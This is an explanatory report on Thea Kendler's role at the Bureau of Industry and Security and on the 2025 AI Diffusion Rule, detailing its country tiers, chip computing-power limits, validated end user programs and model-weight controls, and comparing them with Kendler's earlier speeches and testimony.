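# Thea Kendler and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule

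## What was the AI Diffusion Rule for, and what was Thea Kendler's job?

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, was a US regulation on exports of advanced AI chips and of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, announced it on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Thea D. Rozman Kendler had run export control policy at BIS for three years as Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration. But by the time of the announcement, Matthew Borman held her post in an acting capacity, and BIS quoted him in the launch press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

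BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a web page for exporters, listed Kendler's remarks at the WorldECR Forum, an export control conference, among the bureau's public statements on the subject. Mayer Brown, the law firm that hired her in April 2025, described her in *Former Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, Thea Kendler* (2025) as the senior BIS official leading policy on all such controls, and credited her adviser Aiysha Hussain with leading the drafting of AI regulations. But law firms praise their new partners, and this announcement does not mention the AI Diffusion Rule by name.

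BIS said the rule was meant to keep advanced AI models away from malicious actors while letting trustworthy foreign buyers have both the models and the large groups of chips needed to train them. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said in the same release that it was also meant to keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in the United States and closely allied countries. BIS issued the text as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect at once and invites public comment afterwards. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it, but under the next administration BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

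### How US export controls work

An export license is government permission for a particular export. BIS takes its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and publishes a list of the goods, software and technology it controls. To decide whether a listed item needs a license, BIS weighs the item's technical performance, destination, end user and end use, Kendler (2023) said in *Remarks of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, a speech at Stanford University. If a sale meets the conditions of a license exception, the exporter can ship without applying.

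BIS shares license applications with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Reviewers look at every party to the sale and assess the risk of diversion, in which goods reach a forbidden user or country after a lawful sale. In *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023), testimony to a House subcommittee, Kendler said the agencies reviewed 5,064 applications for China in 2022 and denied or returned about 26 percent of them. Reviews took roughly 90 days on average, against 43 days for the rest of the world. She warned against reading too much into the denial rate, because companies seldom apply for licenses they expect to be denied. BIS announces in advance that it will probably deny licenses for some buyers, a policy called a "presumption of denial". The policy covers many of the Chinese companies on its Entity List, a register of parties that need a license for items under BIS jurisdiction.

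BIS has two other policies that matter for AI chips. Under its foreign direct product rules, it claims authority over goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or tools. Without these rules, a US license requirement would not cover the advanced AI chips that factories in Taiwan make with US tools and software. The other policy is Validated End User (VEU) status, which lets an approved company receive controlled items without a license for each shipment. Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory chip makers, held this status for their factories in China.

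AI chips are hard to regulate because the same processor can help develop a medicine or plan an attack. Kendler told the subcommittee that AI could improve military decision-making, logistics, radar, signals intelligence and jamming, and she quoted a 2021 national commission's description of AI as "the quintessential 'dual-use' technology". Regulators usually allow civilian sales of dual-use goods and refuse military ones. In *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2024), testimony she gave the following month, Kendler argued that this separation fails in China. The Chinese government follows a strategy of "military-civil fusion", which deliberately blurs the line between commercial companies and the defense industry, and it can compel companies to provide information and assistance. If she is right, even a buyer's honest promise of civilian use gives little assurance that a chip will stay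 out of military hands. The alternative is to restrict chips by their performance and apply the restrictions to the whole country.

### The Assistant Secretary's office

The 2018 act requires the president to appoint two Assistant Secretaries to assist the Under Secretary who heads BIS, as the trade lawyer Jeffrey Snyder explained when both posts were filled in 2021. One runs Export Enforcement, whose agents investigate violations, and the other runs Export Administration, which writes the rules and decides on licenses. Kendler ran Export Administration, and from April 2022 she served under Alan Estevez, a former Defense Department logistics official.

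Kendler (2024) told an audience of exporters that in 2023 her staff processed nearly 40,000 license applications, published 45 rules and added 466 names to the Entity List. She said that to build the chip controls, licensing officers, many of them engineers, worked with intelligence agencies to understand what China could do with advanced chips. They then identified the technologies for which China depended on the United States and its allies, and based the rule on what they found.

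When the four departments disagree on a license, the application goes first to an Operating Committee, which heard 614 such applications in 2023. The next level is the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which the Assistant Secretary chairs, according to Kendler's official BIS biography, *Thea Kendler*. Her committee reviewed 45 applications that year, and none went on to the board above it.

She had less of the final say on major rules, which she shaped alongside other officials, some of them at cabinet level. The day after the AI Diffusion Rule came out, Estevez spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. He recalled Sunday afternoon calls with the Secretary of Commerce and the National Security Advisor about the technical parameters of a single control, according to the event transcript, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's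 Role in Protecting Critical Technology*.

Kendler had worked on export controls for twenty years when she took the job. In *Opening Statement of Thea Dwosh Rozman Kendler* (2021), she told the Senate Banking Committee that she began in private practice in September 2001. She then spent ten years as a lawyer in the BIS counsel's office and seven as a prosecutor in the Justice Department section that handles counterintelligence and export control cases. The prosecutions she said she was proudest of included the one against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on charges of operating as a criminal enterprise, stealing trade secrets and defrauding banks. Another led to the extradition of an intelligence officer who had sought trade secrets from an aviation company in Ohio. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Welcomes Bureau of Industry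 and Security Assistant Secretaries*, the Senate confirmed her on December 14, 2021, and she started work on December 20. The post had been vacant since July 2020.

### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

Ten months later BIS issued the first of the controls that led to the AI Diffusion Rule. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the bureau said it wanted to prevent China from using advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The new controls covered the whole country, whereas earlier restrictions had mostly named particular companies.

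The controls restricted both China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them. BIS required licenses to send China certain high-performance chips, computers containing them, and items for use in Chinese supercomputers, and it extended the requirement to chips made abroad with US technology. It also restricted the tools China would need to make such chips itself. License applications to supply a Chinese-owned factory would face a presumption of denial if the factory made logic chips at the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or better, or memory chips above set limits. Americans could no longer support the most advanced Chinese factories without a license.

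Estevez admitted at CSIS that "we didn't get the parameter exactly right" when setting the first threshold for chips. He said hardly anyone on his staff had ever made a semiconductor, and that they learned what makes a good AI chip by talking to chip makers and AI developers. The 2022 test combined a chip's processing speed with its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. A manufacturer could slow the interconnect, keep the processing power and legally sell the chip to China.

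BIS rewrote the test on October 17, 2023. It dropped the interconnect measure and relied on total processing power and a new "performance density" threshold, which measures computing power relative to chip size. Kendler said the new threshold would head off future workarounds. Exporters now had to notify the government before shipping certain chips at or near the limits. BIS also began basing the license requirement on where a company was headquartered, so that Chinese companies could not avoid it by buying chips through subsidiaries abroad.

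BIS's 2023 revision also extended the controls beyond China and the other arms-embargoed countries. Lennart Heim, who researches computing power and AI policy, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast on the AI Diffusion Rule, that the added groups of countries included the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The controls were therefore already expanding geographically more than a year before the AI Diffusion Rule made them worldwide.

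### Diversion and remote access

Two gaps remained, and one was smuggling. A dealer in a country without restrictions could buy chips lawfully and resell them to a Chinese customer. Gregory Allen, who directs the AI center at CSIS, called Singapore "a massive source of smuggling to China" in *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a CSIS podcast recorded on the day of the announcement. He described the rule as an attempt to crack down on that trade, but gave no figures for it. Estevez said enforcement was hard because export agents, who had once needed to stop a large machine from leaving the United States, now policed many goods that were small and never passed through the country.

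The other gap was remote access, which required no smuggling. As Heim said, nobody needs an AI chip in the basement to use one, because a customer can log in to it from anywhere. A data center in Malaysia could lawfully buy chips, keep all of them, and rent their computing power to a Chinese company. An export license governs where a chip goes, and these chips would stay at their declared destination. The 2023 rule on headquarters stopped a Chinese company from buying chips through a foreign branch, but the company could still rent them from an unrelated foreign owner. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* identified such rentals as a loophole that the AI Diffusion Rule was meant to close.

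Adding countries to the list one at a time could not solve either problem for long, because a smuggler or data center developer could move to a country that was not on it. But requiring an ordinary license for every sale worldwide would have overwhelmed BIS. Estevez said that the licensing workload had at least doubled since 2010 while staffing stayed flat, and Allen reported that foreign buyers of as few as twelve chips already complained of long waits. A worldwide requirement was workable only if most harmless sales could avoid the wait for an ordinary license.

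An agreement over Microsoft's partnership with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, gave officials a model for this. By Allen's account, the Emiratis agreed to cut their AI ties with China in return for American technology, and the AI Diffusion Rule applied the same bargain to the rest of the world. BIS had also been considering wider uses of VEU status. In March 2024 Kendler gave exporters the example of an approved company in India that could receive advanced technology without waiting for a license, and asked what they thought of extending the idea. That October BIS created a version of the status for data centers. This status suits the rental problem better than a license does, because the government can examine how an owner runs a data center and who uses it, as well as where the chips are.

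Smuggling and rentals explain why the rule covered so much of the world. It also covered model weights because BIS was concerned about what AI models might soon be able to do. In the text of the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS wrote that advanced models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It cited assessments by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. These dangers could arise even if no chips reached China, because anyone who stole a powerful model's weights from a poorly guarded data center would have the model, wherever the chips that trained it were. The 2022 controls had focused on one country's access to hardware, but by January 2025 BIS was also considering where in the world the most capable models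 could safely be kept.

### Timeline

- **October 7, 2022:** BIS announces the first country-wide controls on advanced chips and chip-making tools for China. The last of them take effect on October 21.
- **October 17, 2023:** BIS corrects the chip threshold, stops Chinese companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries and extends licensing to more countries.
- **October 2, 2024:** BIS publishes the rule creating VEU status for data centers.
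- **December 2024:** BIS issues another interim final rule, on foreign-made products, advanced computing and chip-making equipment, which it clarifies and corrects the next month, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) notes.
- **January 13, 2025:** BIS announces the AI Diffusion Rule.

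## How did the rule limit exports of chips and model weights?

The AI Diffusion Rule required a license to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country, but exempted certain buyers and quantities. BIS said trade would continue largely unimpeded. It estimated that the rule would add 800 submissions, when it already processed nearly 40,000 license applications a year. Kendler signed the rule as Assistant Secretary, although the launch release quoted Borman as acting in that post. Her signature shows only that she issued the rule, and the reasons given in it are the bureau's.

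### The three country groups

Buyers in 18 allied destinations could generally get chips without a license. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS kept its presumption of denial for arms-embargoed countries and Macau. A summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, lists 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Every other country fell into a middle group, which included India, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

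Commentators such as Perkins Coie call the groups Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3. BIS did not use the word "tier" for them in the rule. It listed the allied destinations in a supplement and defined the middle group as the remaining destinations.

BIS gave two criteria for the allied list. A country's government had to have taken steps to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and local conditions had to encourage companies to use advanced AI in ways that served interests shared with the United States. BIS did not give a country-by-country explanation of which countries met these criteria.

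To use the allied exemption, a buyer had to be located in an allied destination, and both the company and its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in the United States or an allied destination. A Chinese company's German office therefore faced a presumption of denial, and the French branch of an Indian company could not use the exemption.

### How BIS measured computing power

BIS stated its limits in Total Processing Performance (TPP), which it calculates for each chip as follows:

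TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers

Manufacturers usually count one multiply-and-add step as two operations. An exporter can therefore calculate a chip's TPP by multiplying its advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip has different scores at different bit lengths, the highest one counts.

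The worldwide license requirement covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP per square millimeter) was 5.92 or more. It covered chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming computers, only if their TPP was at least 4,800. For those, exporters could use an existing license exception, which BIS extended to every country except Macau and the arms-embargoed ones. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) still objected that the rule reached mainstream computing products.

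The number of chips each limit allowed depended on their performance. Perkins Coie equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI work. That is 15,800 TPP each, the score of a chip that performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 15,800 TPP per chip, 26.9 million TPP is about 1,700 chips, which is how many one buyer could receive each year under the low-volume exception. The table converts the other limits in the same way.

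| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume shipment that required advance notice to BIS | 3.2 million | 200 |
| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Total at which an allied buyer's certification had to go to BIS | 253 million | 16,000 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country allocation if doubled | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
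| NVEU ceiling per company per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| NVEU ceiling, last quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| NVEU ceiling, last quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| NVEU ceiling, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The NVEU ceilings convert to round numbers of one particular chip, so BIS probably began with a count of that chip and multiplied by its TPP. But the legal limits were in TPP, so they allowed fewer chips as chips became faster. In a later rule on sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set a threshold of 21,000 TPP and named Nvidia's H200 as a chip below it. If each chip had 21,000 TPP, the low-volume exception would cover about 1,280 chips and a country allocation about 37,600.

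### How an order would move through the system

The rule let an American supplier sell AI chips to a Japanese cloud company, for example, under a license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The buyer first had to sign a one-time certification. In it, the buyer promised not to pass the chips to forbidden users or to companies outside the United States and the allied destinations, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The supplier had to send BIS the certification only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP.

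The rules for an Indian buyer depend on the size of the order. An order for 1,000 chips comes to 15.8 million TPP, which fits within the Low Processing Performance exception. The buyer certifies that it will stay under 26.9 million TPP for the year, and the supplier forwards the certification to BIS. A single shipment of all 1,000 chips would also require advance notice. The annual limit applies to the buyer's ultimate parent, so a company cannot raise its limit by ordering through subsidiaries. An official notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, states that the exception does not cover sales through distributors. BIS justified the exception by saying that these quantities were "well below" what training the most advanced models requires, but it did not show how it chose the limit.

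An order for 5,000 chips would come to 79 million TPP, a tenth of India's country allocation of 790 million, and would need a license. BIS would presume approval as long as the chips it had licensed for India since the start of 2025 stayed within the allocation. The applicant had to submit a purchase order, and the license would generally last one year instead of the usual four. These terms made it harder for a company to reserve a share of the allocation for chips it might never buy. BIS planned to publish running totals so that companies could see how much remained. Once the allocation was used up, BIS would refuse further applications.

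BIS told its officers in 2025 not to enforce the rule, but the instructions on purchase orders and TPP were still in the regulations on August 26, 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations.

Every country in the middle group, including India and Malta, had the same allocation. A country's allocation could rise by up to 100 percent if its government assured the United States that it would protect the chips, but BIS listed no such countries when it issued the rule. The allocation did not count chips that had arrived before 2025, low-volume orders or chips in NVEU data centers. It also did not count chips that private companies in most countries could receive under another exception for development, manufacturing or storage.

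BIS said the allocations would limit diversion, encourage companies to seek VEU status, and still let buyers develop any AI model short of the most advanced. But it did not show how it calculated the figure of 790 million TPP, and its own NVEU figures cast doubt on the claim that buyers could develop such models. BIS set the NVEU ceilings at the size of cluster, or group of linked chips, that it considered about a year behind the leading developers. The 2027 ceiling would have allowed one company 320,000 chips in one country. Everyone who depended on ordinary licenses in that country would have had to share about 50,000.

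### Validated End Users

A company in the middle group that wanted a large data center would have needed VEU status or had to rent from a company that had it. BIS had created the data center VEU program in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule split it into Universal VEU (UVEU) and National VEU (NVEU) status.

UVEU status was for companies based in the United States or an allied destination. One authorization let a company build data centers anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. BIS would decide on complete applications within 30 days where appropriate, and the company had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. In return, it accepted limits on where it put its computing power:

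- no more than 25 percent outside the United States and the allied destinations;
- no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group;
- for companies based in the United States, no more than 50 percent outside the country.

An American company with one million identical chips would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States, and at least 750,000 in the United States and the allied destinations combined. It could send the other 250,000 to the middle group, but no more than 70,000 to any one country, so it would have to spread them over at least four. A French company of the same size would face the 25 and 7 percent limits but would not have to keep any chips in the United States.

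BIS calculated these limits as shares of the total computing power of the controlled chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, so the limits grew with the company. To put 100,000 chips in India, a UVEU would have needed more than 1.4 million in total. In BIS's launch release, Sullivan gave the aim of keeping the most advanced training in the United States and allied countries, which the limits supported. BIS also argued that American developers might need large clusters abroad to stay ahead. Those two aims explain why BIS allowed foreign construction but limited it, though BIS did not explain how it arrived at 25, 7 and 50 percent.

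NVEU status was open to companies based anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, but each authorization covered only one country. A ceiling limited the total number of chips each company could have installed in each country. It rose by about 20,000 chips a quarter until early 2026, and then by about 50,000 a quarter until it reached the 2027 level. BIS said it had studied how large a cluster the biggest AI models needed and how fast those clusters were likely to grow. It then set the ceilings about 12 months, or one generation, behind. This was the fullest explanation BIS gave for any of the chip limits, though it did not publish the analysis.

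Both kinds of VEU had to accept detailed security conditions, listed in AGORA's online copy of the regulation, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Data centers had to meet the federal government's strictest standard for the cloud services it buys, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this each year. Their main server areas could not have windows. Guards had to patrol at all hours unless the site had an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The operator had to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country. It also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in such countries.

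Some of the conditions addressed smuggling. Each VEU had to report twice a year how many controlled chips it had at each facility, including any it had lost, damaged or resold. It also had to keep records for five years and let BIS inspect them. An NVEU applicant also had to explain how it would verify that its chips had not left the approved country. BIS suggested, for example, measuring how long signals took to travel to secure servers nearby.

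NVEUs also had to give BIS lists of their customers. VEUs needed BIS's permission to train a model above the rule's threshold outside the United States and the allied destinations, or to rent chips remotely to a company based outside them for that purpose. Customers could still rent chips to run existing models. BIS could revoke the status of a company that broke the conditions.

The regulation was unclear about whether a company could become an NVEU without an arrangement between its host government and the United States. One provision in AGORA's copy makes such an arrangement a condition of eligibility, while another only allows the United States to seek assurances before it approves the company. Under the stricter reading, a company with excellent security could fail to qualify because its host government had no such arrangement.

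### Model weights

BIS controlled model weights as well as chips because of the risk of theft. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but BIS noted that anyone with the weights can remove such safeguards more easily. Weights are also easy to copy, so one theft could put a model permanently beyond control.

The new control applied to closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. In a simple example, BIS estimated that training a model with N weights on D pieces of data takes about 6 × N × D operations. By that formula, a model with one trillion weights reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion pieces of data. Later training also counted toward the total. If a developer used another model to generate a large part of its training data, it might have had to count the operations behind that model too. Otherwise, a developer could have stayed under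 the threshold by moving some of the work to a different model.

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because it thought controls on weaker models, which were already in use around the world and available from foreign sources, would be ineffective. Government experts expected the next generation, at about 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS called the number of operations a reasonable proxy for a model's ability, because more training generally improves a model of a given design. But it acknowledged that developers of closed models had private methods that produced more capable models from the same amount of computation. A skilled developer could therefore build a dangerous model below the threshold. BIS said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

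Open-weight models were exempt. BIS knew of none that had reached 10^26 operations, and it judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed their risks for the time being. A company could also train an open model further, up to a limit, without bringing it under the control. BIS's explanation set that limit at 2 × 10^25 additional operations, but the control itself set it at 2.5 × 10^25. Both allowed 25 percent of the training operations instead if that was more.

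BIS also exempted closed models that were no more capable than the best open one. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model when a better one was free to download. In effect, the threshold would rise whenever someone published a powerful enough open model. Developers could rely on official guidance to decide whether their model qualified, or ask BIS to classify it.

The control also applied to models trained outside the United States. Under a new foreign direct product rule, BIS claimed authority over the weights of any closed model above the threshold that was trained on advanced chips subject to US export controls. BIS said many foreign developers used such chips. A French company that trained a model in France could therefore need US permission to send the weights to a company in India.

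In its explanation, BIS said it would apply a presumption of denial to every license application for these weights, but the regulation itself applied the presumption only to recipients based outside the United States and the allied destinations. Companies based in the United States or an allied destination could receive the weights without a license and store them anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, as long as the facility met the security conditions by January 15, 2026. They had to keep the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave those machines, so that an intruder could not quickly copy a whole model.

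If the American subsidiary of an Indian company, for example, rented chips from a cloud company in the United States to train a model above the threshold, the cloud company was also supposed to ask whether the customer planned to send the weights abroad. BIS warned that a provider that didn't ask could be helping to break the law.

BIS placed no new restrictions on using models through apps or programming interfaces, which keep the weights on the developer's servers. A hospital in India could pay to use the most advanced American model, even though BIS would probably have refused to let the hospital hold a copy of the weights.

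## What did Kendler say publicly in support of these controls?

In speeches and testimony from 2023 and 2024, Kendler defended the policy that the AI Diffusion Rule grew out of. She wanted to keep advanced AI chips from China's military while making American technology easier to buy for foreign companies that the government had vetted. She is not known to have publicly defended the finished rule, though other officials did.

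### Who spoke for the rule at its launch

Kendler left the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in January 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's trade news report *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses*, which gives no exact date. The docket number on BIS's text of the rule begins with 250107, which probably stands for January 7, 2025. That would explain why the rule carries Kendler's signature even though Borman held her post when BIS announced it.

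Kendler (2024) told exporters in March 2024 that she had made Borman Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary, which put him above her two other deputies and next in line after her, and called him a "national treasure". In the launch release, BIS quoted him calling export controls a "unique tool" for a technology with both civilian and military uses. He said the rule would counter the use of AI in weapons and create ways for trusted partners to use AI for the benefit of civil society. Borman called AI "quintessential" dual-use technology, as Kendler often had, but both were repeating the 2021 national commission, so the shared phrase is not evidence of what she thought of the rule.

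The other three officials in the release were more senior. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule accounted for adversaries' capabilities and allies' wish to share in the benefits of AI. Sullivan said it would give foreign governments and companies more clarity and counter "serious circumvention" of the existing controls. Estevez stressed that AI models would only grow more powerful. Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) reports that Raimondo also said on a call that day that the 120-day comment period would let the next administration gather opinions, and that she fully expected that administration might change the rule. Two days later Julia Khersonsky, one of the deputies in Kendler's old office, gave the public briefing that BIS posted for exporters.

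BIS listed Kendler's remarks at the WorldECR Forum on the same page, which is the most direct link between her words and the rule. WorldECR (2024), the publication that runs the forum, announced that she would speak in London on BIS regulation, policy direction and what the bureau expected of industry. BIS probably meant her speech at the London forum, held on December 3 and 4, 2024, because the WorldECR (2024) program for Washington two weeks earlier does not include her. She could have explained the bureau's thinking in London, but she could not have answered objections to the rule, which BIS did not publish until six weeks later.

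### Why she wanted to restrict AI chips

Kendler made her fullest arguments for chip controls in the weeks after BIS tightened them in October 2023. At a briefing on November 6, she said the controls focused on "critical building block technologies" for the supercomputers China wanted, according to the edited remarks in WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*. She was concerned about China using American technology to modernize its military. Three days later at Stanford, she described AI as a military capability that runs on supercomputers, which depend on advanced chips. If that is right, restricting chips is a practical way to limit that capability, because a government can block shipments of processors more easily than the spread of ideas.

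At Stanford, Kendler denied the Chinese government's claim that the controls were an attempt to hold back China's economy. She said the United States did not want to separate the two economies or hinder China's development. She described a "scalpel approach", which would restrict a few sensitive technologies and leave other trade alone. She also said that BIS is in the Commerce Department "by design", because Commerce is especially sensitive to the needs of American industry.

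In testimony that December, Kendler said the controls were already having an effect. As evidence, she said China's only maker of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, had made no major advance since reaching the much older 90-nanometer generation. She added that SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, had removed its 14-nanometer process from the services on its website. Neither fact is strong evidence. The lithography company was behind before the controls, as Kendler partly acknowledged when she said the controls had added to its difficulties. SMIC could have stopped advertising the process without losing the ability to use it.

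She also told the subcommittee that China was still looking for ways to get high-end chips. This was the closest she came in 2023 to arguing for controls far beyond China. But the remedy she described was narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule. Reviewers would deny a license where there was evidence of a substantial risk of diversion. Under the later rule, BIS would also have refused licenses once a country's allocation ran out, even without evidence against the buyer.

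### Allies and the limits of acting alone

Kendler repeatedly warned that the United States could not control most technologies alone. She compared such attempts to "damming half the river", a phrase she credited to Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of BIS. If other countries make the same product, the adversary buys it from them, and the American company loses the sale with no gain in security. She noted at Stanford that Congress had told BIS for decades to favor controls shared with other countries and to consider whether foreign suppliers already offered an item.

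Countries traditionally agree on shared controls through four international groups, each covering particular kinds of weapons or technology. One of them, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers most dual-use goods. The groups decide unanimously, so any member can block a decision. Kendler said Russia, a Wassenaar member, had obstructed that group's work on emerging technologies, and she therefore favored smaller coalitions. Her main example was the 39 economies, including the United States, that restricted exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

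Kendler told Congress that US exports of microelectronics to Russia had stopped and exports from the other coalition members had fallen by about 98 percent, but that worldwide exports had fallen by only about 56 percent, or $3.4 billion. By those figures, about $2.7 billion in trade remained, nearly all of it from countries outside the coalition, which supports her point about other suppliers.

AI chips were a partial exception to her warning. She argued that the United States could act alone when it dominated a technology, and that its foreign direct product rules gave it "unique control" over advanced chips. No international group had agreed to the chip controls, but she said the danger was serious enough that "we could not wait". She added that the other countries making the most advanced chip-making equipment had adopted similar restrictions of their own.

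At Stanford, Kendler said that American dominance in a technology today did not guarantee dominance tomorrow. Her reasoning therefore supports a unilateral rule on AI chips only while buyers cannot get comparable chips elsewhere. It also gives BIS a reason not to push buyers to look for other suppliers. She did not say how BIS would know when a control had begun to do more harm than good.

### Easier access for trusted buyers

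By January 2024 Kendler was talking more about who should get American technology. In testimony to the House that month, she said that export controls draw "a clear line about who we trust". She said partners that shared American values and security concerns would benefit from trade in dual-use technology, and others would not. She called the result a "trusted technology ecosystem". A year later Raimondo used nearly the same expression in the press release announcing the rule.

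Kendler told exporters in March 2024 that BIS had removed some license requirements for close allies among the trusted partners and made license exceptions easier to use, which left its staff more time for riskier sales. She said the bureau was considering further steps for Britain and Australia, whose parliaments had passed new laws to protect defense information and technology. BIS applied similar reasoning in the AI Diffusion Rule when it made a government's efforts to prevent diversion one of the two criteria for the allied list.

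She also extended the idea beyond allies. American and multinational companies had told BIS they were looking for new places to run advanced operations, and foreign governments had told it they considered American technology unmatched. Kendler said she wanted controlled items to be "readily accessible in countries eager to join the United States" in using them responsibly. She acknowledged that some countries where companies already worked had no export control laws, and thanked the companies for bringing their own compliance programs. On this view, BIS could trust a well-run company even where it could not rely on the local government to control exports.

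She gave the company in India with VEU status as an example of how to do this. Unlike a license, its authorization would not expire, and firms reshipping American goods from other countries could use it too.

She took a similar message to Dubai that May. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Assistant Secretary of Commerce Bullish on Bilateral Strategic Technology Cooperation* (2024) reported that she was "bullish" about working with the United Arab Emirates and said it was ahead of its region in adopting export controls. The council promotes trade between the two countries, so it had reason to emphasize the encouraging parts. It also reported her saying that BIS worked on AI primarily to keep the most sophisticated American technology from China. When companies at the meeting pressed her to shorten license reviews, she told them that BIS tried to keep its rules "as targeted and tailored as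 possible" and asked them to describe what they would need in four years.

Kendler's clearest endorsement of a policy that later became part of the AI Diffusion Rule came on September 30, 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced Validated End User (VEU) status for data centers. In the BIS release *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), she said data centers committed to "the highest security standards" would get easier access to advanced American technology. Four departments would review each applicant, and the government could require site inspections and assurances from the host country. BIS said in the release that it was developing further regulations for the program.

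### Which parts of the rule her arguments support

Kendler never set out her reasoning as a single argument, but her speeches and testimony contain these premises:

1. Advanced AI chips can strengthen a military, and in China the government can obtain technology from civilian companies.
2. When the United States blocks direct sales, China looks for other routes, including foreign subsidiaries.
3. The United States can control advanced chips made abroad while their manufacturers depend on American tools, although it would do better with allies.
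4. Companies and countries that protect the technology should be able to get it with less delay.

These are good reasons to license sales in countries where diversion is likely, and to give vetted buyers a quicker route. To justify the whole rule, BIS also had to argue that chips could leak through so many countries that only a worldwide requirement would work, and that a large amount of computing power in a friendly country is itself a risk, even if no chips are diverted. Without the second claim, it is hard to see why BIS would limit how much computing power an honest buyer in Poland or India could have. Kendler did not argue for either claim in these speeches and testimony.

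| Part of the rule | Support in Kendler's earlier statements | What she did not argue for |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide license requirement | China was seeking ways around the controls | Licensing sales to every country |
| Allied exemption | Close partners should face fewer license requirements | The choice of 18 destinations |
| UVEU and NVEU status | Secure, vetted data centers should get chips more easily | Limits on how many chips an approved company could install abroad |
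| Country allocations | None | A fixed total for each country |
| Controls on model weights | AI has serious military uses | Licenses for the weights themselves |

The allied list also fits poorly with what she had said about partners. The coalition against Russia had 39 members, but the United States and the 18 allied destinations make only 19, so BIS left at least 20 coalition members off the list. It also left off India and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, which Kendler had praised for their growing role in technology supply chains. Companies in all these places could still apply for NVEU status, so the rule did not contradict her hopes for them outright. But buyers there would have faced limits that she had not mentioned when she talked about making technology readily accessible.

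Her "scalpel" metaphor is open to a similar objection. Kendler had used it to describe controls on China and had promised to spare ordinary trade. The rule covered a narrow range of technology, the most powerful chips and closed models, but its license requirement applied worldwide. Whether the rule would have spared ordinary trade depends on how well its exceptions would have worked.

### How the launch case differed from hers

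In the launch release, BIS made some of the same points, including that AI has both civilian and military uses and that its benefits should be shared with partners. Kendler's case had centered on China's military, but BIS did not name China, though it referred to foreign adversaries and arms-embargoed countries. It gave more weight to what any malicious actor might do with a powerful model.

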